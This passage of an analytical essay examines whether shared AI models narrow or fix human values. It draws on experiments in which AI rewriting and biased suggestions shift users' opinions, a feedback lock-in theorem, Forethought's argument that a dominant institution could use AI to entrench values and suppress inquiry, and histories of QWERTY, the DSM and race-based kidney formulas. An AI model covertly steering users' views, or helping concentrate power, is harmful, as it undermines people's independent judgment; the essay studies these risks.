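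Another 180 people then compared the original and rewritten versions of comments by people who shared their stance, and chose the one closer to their values without knowing which was which. American supporters of same-sex marriage chose the rewritten version 68% of the time. American opponents chose the original 57% of the time.

Models newer than GPT-4 don't always soften what people say. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit versions by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. On 100-point scales, readers rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident based on the AI versions than on the writers' own paragraphs. The AI versions also made the writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures. The writers had said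 they didn't want to seem more extreme, yet they edited the AI text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up, warnings about such distortions made no reliable difference.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of a model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. The researchers randomly assigned access to a model, but participants chose how much to use it, so those without a strong opinion may have relied on it most. The two results are compatible if the model's effect depends on what people delegate. Röttger's writers had already given the model their position, and its text expressed that position more forcefully. Some heavy users in the essay study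 probably left both the position and the writing to the model.

Rewriting can therefore weaken an objection before anyone receives it. Suppose the devout families use the model to write to its developer. If it changes their letters as GPT-4 changed the comments on marriage, a complaint about religious duty will arrive as a request for kindness and inclusion. The developer will learn that the families are unhappy but may misunderstand why, even though the families' values haven't changed.

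### Do users' own views move?

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether writing with a model also changes what people think. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, while an assistant suggested sentence completions biased towards one side. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the assistant had shifted their attitudes towards its position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings before or after the task did not prevent this, and that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments.

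One reason may be that people who accept a suggestion feel they wrote it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, found that suggestions gave people ideas before they had finished working out their own, but that the writers still felt in control.

Conversation with a model can also shift moral judgments. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from overall consequences. The 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each group moved towards its own model's way of reasoning. Straight after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based thinking and 0.98 in outcome-based thinking.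 Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

One gap had shrunk by about two fifths and the other by about a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues call this a slight decay. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, the rule-based model appeared to reduce support for most of 11 proposed policies, including legal assisted dying, by strengthening rule-based thinking. The conversations were not about those policies.

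*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 53 people in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned after two weeks. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and a chatbot tried to raise their low ratings and lower their high ones. Among the 26 people it pushed in both directions, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later.

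Two weeks is a short time over which to measure a moral outlook, and larger studies of political attitudes suggest that most of the effect of one conversation fades. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made people feel 9.75 points warmer towards the other party, but most of that increase had gone a week later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, instructed models to argue for particular British policies and contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. By then, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

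Nobody repeated these conversations over a long period, so the results don't cover someone who consults a model every week for years. The researchers had also made nearly all of these models take a side, while an ordinary assistant is supposed to be objective. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a developer, or an insurer that gives the model hidden instructions, could do to users' views than of what a normal conversation does to them.

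There is also a gap between a shift in average opinion and a narrowing of opinion. If a model moves everyone five points in the same direction, people disagree as much as they did before. Their views narrow only if those who are furthest from the model move most. In the simplest case:

new view = old view + k × (model's view − old view)

If k is 0.1, two people who started 40 points apart will end up 36 points apart. Most persuasion experiments report only the average shift, so they can't show whether people moved closer together. Teng's participants did, but the chatbot had been instructed to push them towards the middle. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers come across as more alike. It added 18.3 points of apparent confidence for writers who had seemed unsure and only 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident, and the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Nobody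 has yet shown a similar narrowing of users' values under ordinary use.

### Schools, newspapers and search engines

People copied one another long before they had AI models. Schools teach one curriculum to millions of children, newspapers reprint the same reports, and most people who use a search engine probably read the same few results. Many experiments compare people who use a model with people who work alone, which overstates the model's effect if its users would otherwise have consulted a newspaper or a website. It is better to compare the model with whatever it replaces, and the comparison has to cover many people at once because variety can only be measured across a group.

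Several studies include part of this comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models against human persuaders, including world champion debaters. Among the people they contacted again months later, the humans' effect on opinions had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 points, which was too small to detect, and the models' lasting advantage was only 1.5 points. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes that all went in much the same direction, even when they were told only to correct the grammar.

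Peter and colleagues cite work by Wright and colleagues in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than basic web searches. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared search pages on disputed health topics with and without an AI summary. The summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. Each summary stressed either benefits or harms, so an even-handed one might have a smaller effect.

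None of these studies compares a model with a school or a newspaper, and none measures how varied people's values are after they switch from one source to another. The number of sources may matter more than how persuasive each one is. Competing newspapers push their readers in different directions, so some of their influence cancels out across a country. A shared model could reduce variety more, even with a weaker influence, if it pushed everyone the same way. But in a village with one school and one church, the model may give people their first exposure to views their neighbours don't hold. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, found that 59% of those who talked with a chatbot that opposed their views changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced one.

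### Grounds for objection

The daughter could object to the model's advice because she knew what her father believed and could imagine a family choosing differently. If her friends, the hospital's leaflet and the parish newsletter all repeated the model's advice, she might still feel uneasy, but she would find it harder to say what was wrong. Narrowing would then weaken Pettit's first condition, that people can find grounds to object.

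Warning people that a model is biased reduces its influence only somewhat. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its influence by 28%. The model was correcting errors in this study, so it would not be a loss if such conversations made people's beliefs more alike.

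Convergence doesn't show that views have become harder to change, either. In Hackenburg's experiments, conversations with a median length of 14 minutes moved opinions by about 13 points, and most of the change had disappeared within months. Opinions that move so easily are not firmly held. None of these experiments directly tested whether relying on a model makes people harder to persuade. A direct test would take people who had relied on one model for a year and similar people who hadn't, give both groups the same good argument against the model's view, and compare how many changed their minds. Outside a laboratory, changing people's minds would also depend on someone still making the argument.

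## Can feedback between a model and its users fix values in place?

The effect of a single conversation with a model mostly fades, but someone who consults it every week is exposed to the same view again before the last effect has worn off. The developer may also be training the next version on what that person and millions of others write. The third premise of the argument for entrenchment is that this feedback fixes values in place.

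Qiu and colleagues hypothesized that such feedback will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. They tested this with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

### How an opinion comes back as evidence

The theorem concerns a quantity that people can measure. Suppose the families want to know how many men in their eighties leave hospital alive after a week on a ventilator. Each family keeps gathering evidence, say from relatives and friends, that is noisy but right on average. A family that relied on this evidence alone would get steadily closer to the true figure.

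In the theorem's setup, users communicate only through the model. At each step, they tell the model what they believe and how confident they are. The model combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone, and each user combines this report with their own evidence. Users treat the report as independent even though it partly reflects their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice. They then report their inflated confidence to the model, which likewise treats their beliefs as independent even though they partly reflect its earlier report.

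λ1 is the model's trust in each user, meaning how strongly it learns from what users tell it, and λ2 is each user's trust in the model. A trust of 1 means treating the other party's belief as no less reliable than one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means dividing the other party's stated confidence by ten. N is the number of participants, including the model, so there are N − 1 users.

Suppose the model's confidence rises by one unit for no good reason. Each user's confidence then rises by λ2. The model hears this from all N − 1 users and gives each of them a weight of λ1, so its own confidence rises again, by

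(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

Each round trip multiplies the echo by (N − 1)λ1λ2, so the echo dies away if this number is below 1. At 0.9, fifty round trips shrink it to about half a percent of its original size, while at 1.1 they multiply it by 117. Genuine evidence arrives at a steady rate, so an echo that grows exponentially eventually outweighs all of it, and the shared belief stops moving. The threshold is therefore 1. Qiu and colleagues derive it by writing all the trust levels as a matrix and finding its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which confidence grows at each step. This eigenvalue is the square root of (N − 1)λ1λ2, because a round trip takes two steps.

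Beliefs converge on the true figure with probability 1 at or below the threshold and with probability zero above it. (The theorem as printed refers to each user's private average, which always converges on the truth, but the proof concerns the belief users hold after listening to the model.) With 100 users, the threshold is crossed when the product of the two trust levels exceeds 0.01, for example if both are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but they don't estimate either level for real users or models.

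In an extended version, trust varies from person to person and changes slowly over time. Whether the group passes the threshold then depends on the sum of λ1 × λ2 over all users. In a group of 100, eleven devoted users with a product of 0.1 each would be enough. The sceptics would eventually be convinced too, because their discount stays fixed while the model's confidence grows without limit. Real sceptics might trust a model less as it became absurdly certain, which could end the loop.

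Above the threshold, the final belief is certain to be wrong, but it may be only slightly wrong. If the model adds no evidence, the belief settles on an average of what users found, in which all users count equally and the earliest evidence counts most. When users make independent errors, this average is typically off by at most a tenth as much as one user's first estimate with 100 users, and at most a thousandth as much with a million. The danger is greater if the early estimates share a mistake, for instance because all the families' doctors learned from the same outdated textbook. Later evidence would normally correct that mistake, but in a locked-in group it arrives too late to do so.

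### One model or ten

Qiu and colleagues' formula can be used to compare one model with several, though they don't make that comparison themselves. Suppose the 100 users split into ten groups of ten, each with its own model.

| | One model with 100 users | Ten models with 10 users each |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the two trust levels needed for lock-in | above 0.01 | above 0.1 |
| Each trust level, if the two are equal | above 0.1 | above 0.32 |
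| Typical error of a locked-in belief, relative to one user's first estimate | up to 0.1 | up to 0.32 |

If both trust levels are 0.2, the single model passes the threshold (100 × 0.04 = 4), while the ten models stay below it (10 × 0.04 = 0.4). If trust is high enough for the ten to lock in as well, each may settle on a different error. These errors tend to be larger because fewer people contribute to each model, but people can compare two models' answers and see that at least one is wrong, which they can't do when there is only one model.

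The comparison assumes that the model trusts each user just as much when it has a hundred users as when it has ten. Qiu and colleagues note that people don't behave this way: a poll of five million strangers may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Suppose instead that the model divides a fixed total trust, L, equally among its users, so that λ1 = L / (N − 1). The growth factor is then

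(N − 1) × L / (N − 1) × λ2 = L × λ2

The number of users cancels out, so concentration makes no difference to the threshold. If the model also gives all its users together no more weight than its own evidence, and users trust the model no more than they trust themselves, the feedback loop cannot pass the threshold.

Real training is probably closer to this second case. A developer decides how much users' feedback counts relative to everything else the model learns from. OpenAI made such a decision in April 2025, when it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Having more users doesn't automatically give their feedback more influence, although a developer may well give more weight to a larger dataset.

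Concentration can also do harm without any threshold. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly average their views with those of the people they listen to and the output of an AI system trained on everyone's views. In this model people always end up agreeing, but the distance between their shared view and the plain average of the original evidence varies.

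If the system retrains quickly, its output follows current opinion, in which a large and close-knit group already has too much influence, and feeding that output back adds to the imbalance. Above a certain retraining speed, essentially no way of weighting people's views in training reliably improves on having no AI at all, but when retraining is slow enough, some weightings do. Giving a minority extra weight helps when the groups are moderately separate but can overcorrect when they rarely mix, so it is not a dependable remedy.

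Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one global system with several local ones, such as community websites, that each learn from people who know about a particular topic. The local systems improved learning in every environment they considered. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one topic, though it may have improved learning on others.

Their result about speed doesn't count against the quick corrections that make a shared model attractive, because a developer can repair faults quickly and still learn from public opinion slowly. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering update, for example, didn't require retraining on users' latest opinions.

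### Simulated and real users

In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions, and the same model played an authority they consulted. The opinions came from four debates on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court judge, failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority saw the group's opinions and responded with a single opinion. The simulated people then updated their opinions based on how much their instructions told them to trust the authority.

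On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg debate, they began with an average close to 0.5 and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The researchers report the same pattern across eight runs.

The instructions probably produced part of this result. The authority was described as an expert and had to choose one of the existing opinions, while the simulated people had to take an unambiguous stance and could not call the issue complex. No new evidence arrived during the simulation, so nothing could have reversed the group's shift. Feedback can evidently lead language models to agree under these conditions, but people may be more stubborn, and they have other sources of information.

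Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a record of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over twelve months. The researchers used language models to help extract 5.4 million concepts and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts drawn at random from them usually lay on distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

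Over time, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

Qiu and colleagues then looked at three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions had absorbed users' opinions and were reinforcing them, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at each switch. On the main measure it did all three times, and other measures mostly showed the same pattern. A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences such as language and conversation length. Version updates were associated with lower diversity in all six tests, but only two results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

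A sudden change in the trend is better evidence of feedback than a gradual decline, because most other influences on users change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer training data. If it refused more political questions, people might stop asking them, and their messages would become less varied even without feedback. The study also measured what people brought up in conversation, which can narrow while their beliefs stay the same. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as early-stage.

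The models in the data are several generations old, and people now use their successors for far more purposes. A convincing replication would use current models and randomly assign people to them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers could run such experiments on their own chatbots, and that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Acemoglu and colleagues support the general worry about feedback, but only with theory, so their work is not a replication.

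### Facts and values

Families can't measure how much weight a dying man's faith deserves, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for them to converge on a false answer. The theorem applies fairly directly if moral questions have true answers and experience gives people imperfect evidence about them. If moral questions have no true answers, the part about converging on a false belief doesn't apply.

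People can grow more confident in their values whether or not there is a truth about which values are right. If they treat the model's agreement as a second opinion when it partly repeats their own, they will become surer without having found any new reason. A mother's account of her three weeks on a ventilator should then influence the group, whichever view it supports, but a group that is already almost certain will barely change its mind. People could still object and be heard, but their objections would change very little.

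A model that pools its users' values can also do harm well below the threshold, for the same reason an ensemble can. People can disagree about values without anyone having made an error. If the model gave a devout family and their secular neighbours the average of their views, it would serve at least one household badly.

Many moral disagreements contain a factual question, such as how many patients survive on a ventilator. If feedback fixed people's estimate too low, more families would choose comfort care even though their values hadn't changed. The theorem applies best to factual questions like this, but outsiders can also break the feedback loop most easily there, because a hospital's records don't depend on what anybody has asked a chatbot.

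### Options that nobody tries again

Feedback can also fix a practice in place by stopping people from gathering evidence about the alternatives. Hedden and Raghavan think this is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

Suppose 70% of families who choose a short trial period on the ventilator are later content with their decision, compared with 50% of those who choose comfort care at once. Nobody knows these figures. Five families try each option, and by chance two are content with the trial period and three with comfort care. A model that recommends whatever has gone best so far will recommend comfort care, because its record is 60% against 40% for the trial period. As more families follow the advice, the record for comfort care drifts towards 50%. Unless an unlucky run takes that record below 40%, the model will keep recommending comfort care, and the trial period's record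 will stay at 40% because no more families try it.

Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate algorithms are less likely than a single shared one to end in this kind of failure. If a group with a single shared record has a probability p of settling on the worse option after certain early results, then k groups that start from those same results but keep separate records have a probability pᵏ of all settling on it. With p = 0.3 and three groups, that is about 0.03. If at least one group settles on each option, plenty of evidence about both will eventually accumulate.

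Success here means only that someone with access to all the records would know which option was better. Families whose model had settled on the worse option would keep getting that advice until someone compared the results. Having several models would therefore help these families only if hospitals or researchers pooled their results.

The proof also assumes that everyone picks whatever looks best at the time, and Hedden and Raghavan explain why they might not. A shared algorithm could explore deliberately by favouring options with little evidence behind them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept an algorithm that explored ideally, since nobody wants to buy a worse car to inform later buyers, but Google and Netflix already test options with lower estimated quality. Small random variations, differences in taste, or a minority who ignore the recommendations can also generate enough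 evidence for everybody.

In hiring, firms can't all employ the same favourite candidate, so they have to try others. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of this case, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one. An ensemble that started with all the separate algorithms' information identified the best candidates about as well as they did and had better overall results.

People learn about a value by living by it, or watching others do so, and judging the results against some standard. If hospitals record only pain and length of stay, comfort care will probably look better however many devout families choose the ventilator, because the records leave out what those families cared about. More trials can't settle which standard to use. Judging the results may also take years, since a daughter may not regret a decision until long afterwards, and her father can't say whether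 it was right.

But people's disagreements about values offer some protection against values becoming fixed. Many devout families will choose the ventilator whatever the model recommends, and their neighbours will hear how it went. If a shared model gradually narrowed the range of its users' values, people would stop trying the unpopular option and this protection would be lost.

### Preserving values on purpose

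A developer who notices harmful feedback can interrupt it by changing what the model learns from. Another argument for lock-in is that people who want their values to last could use AI to make sure they do. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), and the philosopher William MacAskill develops it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Both works assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI and Lock-in* defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

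In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complained that MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, mixed up different things under the term "value lock-in". In the 2025 essay, MacAskill calls the term awkward and focuses on path dependence, in which early and possibly accidental choices shape what happens much later. He follows Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in treating a value as locked in once powerful people are very unlikely to adopt a different one, even if they could. By that definition, an AI model's value can be locked in even if the model's developer could quickly replace it.

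The argument starts from the claim that writing preserves values poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that later technology created. An AI system that had learned a set of values in detail could apply them to new cases. Its digital copies needn't decay, because error correction repairs small faults, and keeping copies in many places protects against local disasters. This doesn't require a dominant model, since a small religious order could preserve its values in the same way.

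Someone must then be able to build AI systems that reliably pursue the stored values. Developers' uneven success in shaping their models' character suggests they can't yet do this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is probably achievable with enough time, partly because the systems would need only human-level ability and could be slow and expensive to check. That reason holds only if the institution is dominant, because one with serious rivals couldn't compete using systems much less efficient than theirs.

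The systems must also keep those values while they learn about a changing world. An institution could restart the original version whenever a difficult case came up, which MacAskill compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. It could also ask many systems with slightly different experiences and follow the majority, which would cancel out random drift. Variety among AI systems would then make the institution's values harder to change. As a last resort, it could forbid philosophical inquiry that might unsettle those values. An institution could do all this to its own systems without dominating anybody, but it would need great power to stop such inquiry elsewhere.

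Dominance matters most for the next premise, that nobody overthrows the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power, whose AI systems do all its essential work and watch for threats. Such an institution might use one model or many. A company whose model advises a billion people has considerable influence, but not this kind of power.

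MacAskill describes several ways values could become fixed without a single dominant power. A country could lock in its own values and keep a stable share of world power, or two countries could sign a treaty that AI systems enforce indefinitely. If defence became permanently much easier than attack, many powers could each keep their own values, leaving the world with a variety of fixed values.

Finally, someone has to want to lock values in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that lock-in would be feasible and say little about how likely it is. MacAskill thinks the motive is common and cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 their faith had disappeared from Europe. He adds that rulers needn't secure permanent power at the first attempt. A world government that could secure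 ten years in power might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then forty more.

The argument needs all these premises, and its supporters are not equally sure of them. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in its own series on why this century may be the most important in history, and describes the series' main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough. In it, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up growth and invention could achieve it. They are less sure that they have ruled out every source of drift.

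This argument only weakly supports the claim that today's shared models entrench values. It depends much more on control of armies and economies than on how many people take advice from one model, and most of its premises could hold in a world with many models.

One of MacAskill's routes is closer to present practice. Children don't inherit their parents' values exactly, and he suggests that moral progress may depend on new minds that can form their own views. But developers choose the values they want each new model to have, and an existing model may help write its successor's training data, as Claude does. If people relied on each successor for moral advice, the values of the 2020s could pass from one model to the next without a dictator or anyone deciding to keep them. A developer could check for this by comparing each new model's judgements with those of people who have never consulted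 a model, while such people can still be found.

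## Have shared standards in the past been easy or hard to change?

Shared AI models are only a few years old, so nobody can check how their values hold up over decades. Keyboards, diagnostic manuals, medical formulas and legal codes have longer histories. Many people came to rely on each, and some later wanted something different.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modelled buyers choosing between two new technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is best for them at that moment and keeps it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the details.

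In the example below, a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

| | Value of A to the next buyer | Value of B to the next buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who naturally prefers A | 10 + a | 5.5 + b |
| Buyer who naturally prefers B | 8.5 + a | 10 + b |

At first everyone follows their own taste. But if the first two buyers choose A, the next buyer who prefers B will get a payoff of 10.5 from A and only 10 from B. That buyer chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. B can win in the same way, but it needs a lead of five buyers because the people who prefer A have a stronger preference.

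Buyers arrive in random order, like a series of coin tosses. A has a 5/7 chance of gaining a two-user lead before B gains a five-user lead, so B wins two times in seven. With equal numbers of users, A is worth 1.5 more to the average person, so the market can settle on the worse technology even though no buyer has made a mistake. Once B is 100 users ahead, a buyer who prefers A would need a subsidy of more than 95.5 to choose it.

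This result holds only if the benefits of popularity keep growing. Arthur notes that if they level off, both technologies can survive. In his model, buyers also never act together, but real users sometimes do.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked when firms that could all move to a better standard would fail to do so. If the firms have the same preferences and know everything about one another, they all switch, because each can count on the others to follow. If they are unsure of one another, they may all wait. Suppose two hospitals would each gain 2 if both adopted a new format for patient records, but a hospital that switched alone would lose 3. Neither will switch unless it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to switch too. Talking can solve the problem when both want the change, but it can make it worse when their preferences differ.

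### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of this theory is the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), a Milwaukee printer, Christopher Latham Sholes, spent six years trying to perfect his typewriter, and rearranged the keys so that the type bars would jam less often. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon had designs that couldn't jam. The main row of one rival keyboard had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

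By the mid-1890s the typewriter industry was converging on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists learned the layout most offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Other manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could rearrange their keys more easily than typists could relearn them.

David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a set of US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which found that August Dvorak's rival layout was so much faster that it repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

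In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their shorter article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes a Navy experiment that retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout and 18 on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%. But the Navy's report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the averages of the first four and last four tests. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, was the Navy's top expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

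In the mid-1950s a US government agency commissioned a more careful test. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that had stayed with QWERTY.

David argued that employers didn't retrain their typists because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. That risk might deter an investment that takes years to pay off, but hardly one that pays off in the Navy's figure of ten days, which should have looked suspicious for that reason alone. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the problem of 1873 as its designers could have found.

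David may still be right about how QWERTY became universal, but he has much less support for the claim that it was the wrong keyboard. It also isn't clear that QWERTY is entrenched, because few people seem to want to change it. Anyone can now switch a computer to Dvorak's layout for free and only needs to practice, but hardly anyone does. The keyboard is therefore a poor precedent for disputes about values, in which people do want something different.

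### A diagnosis in the psychiatric manual

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the conditions that American psychiatrists officially regard as disorders. According to *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015), the first edition, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, classed it as a "sexual deviation". The label also harmed people who never saw a psychiatrist. *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* (Schmeck, 1974) reported campaigners' complaint that gay people tended to lose jobs and housing because of it.

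Evidence against classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder had existed for years. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men with those of 30 heterosexual men and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists mostly ignored such research until activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The association then gave activists places on its panels. In 1972 one speaker was John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who wore a disguise because he feared for his career.

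In the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), Robert Spitzer, who led a subcommittee on the question, argued against classifying homosexuality as a disorder. The association's diagnostic manual had listed homosexuality without defining it. Spitzer proposed that a disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function in society. By his account, almost everything else in the manual passed this test and homosexuality did not. He argued that if falling short of some ideal were enough, psychiatrists would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism and male chauvinism.

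The association's trustees voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to remove the diagnosis in December 1973, Time reported. About 200 psychiatrists who disagreed petitioned for a members' referendum. The association announced on 8 April 1974 that 5,854 members had supported the trustees, 3,810 had opposed them and 367 had abstained. About half of the roughly 20,000 members took part, and gay people outside the profession had no vote.

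As a compromise, the trustees had also created a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were unhappy about being attracted to their own sex. Drescher says that this legitimised attempts to change their orientation. The association later renamed the diagnosis and didn't drop it until 1987, by which time critics were asking whether people who were unhappy about being short had a disorder too.

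The single manual helped the campaigners because they could target one organisation and one page instead of 20,000 psychiatrists, but it had also given the label much of its authority. The campaigners had no stated reason to argue with until their pressure led the association to produce one. Spitzer's test didn't settle everything, and he later argued in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* that the underlying dispute was about a value judgment concerning heterosexuality.

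### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. For about two decades, the standard American formulas raised the estimate if the patient was Black. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* gives the increase as 21.2% in one formula and 15.9% in the other.

The researchers who developed these formulas had found higher creatinine levels in Black participants than in others with the same measured kidney function. But *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that only 12% of the 1,628 people studied to develop the first formula were Black. The study's staff had assigned race without explicit criteria, probably by skin color.

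The adjustment could delay a transplant. American patients who aren't yet on dialysis start building up waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the formula gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate is multiplied by 1.159, which raises it to 20.9 and leaves him above the cutoff.

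The race adjustment was visible on laboratory reports, which typically gave two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). A busy doctor only had to read the right line and had no need to ask why race was in the calculation. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications ranging from lists of diseases to racial categories under apartheid, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that people stop noticing a classification once they have built their routines, forms and software around it. The people it fits badly tend to be the first to notice it.

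A few hospitals acted early. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston dropped the race adjustment in 2017, after medical students questioned it. In July 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a task force. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force worked for ten months and then recommended a formula that researchers had recalculated without race.

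The task force could only make recommendations. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* reports that 65.8% of laboratories in one survey had adopted the main new formula by 2023. The national transplant network, OPTN, had more power because every transplant programme must follow its rules. Its board banned race-based estimates on 27 June 2022, and the ban took effect a month later. SRTR's *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* reports that a further rule came into force on 5 January 2023. The rule gave programmes 365 days to review their lists and restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost.

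A study of 181,314 transplant candidates found that 21,119 had waiting time restored, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slightly from month to month. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly at the start and later declined in parallel. The researchers compared trends before and after the policy began, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

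The correction missed many people. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings were changed in the first year. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 patients at one hospital were eligible, but 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed to prove their case and nine had died. Of the 274, 109 got waiting time back. Transplant centres also differed in how consistently they applied the rule, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*.

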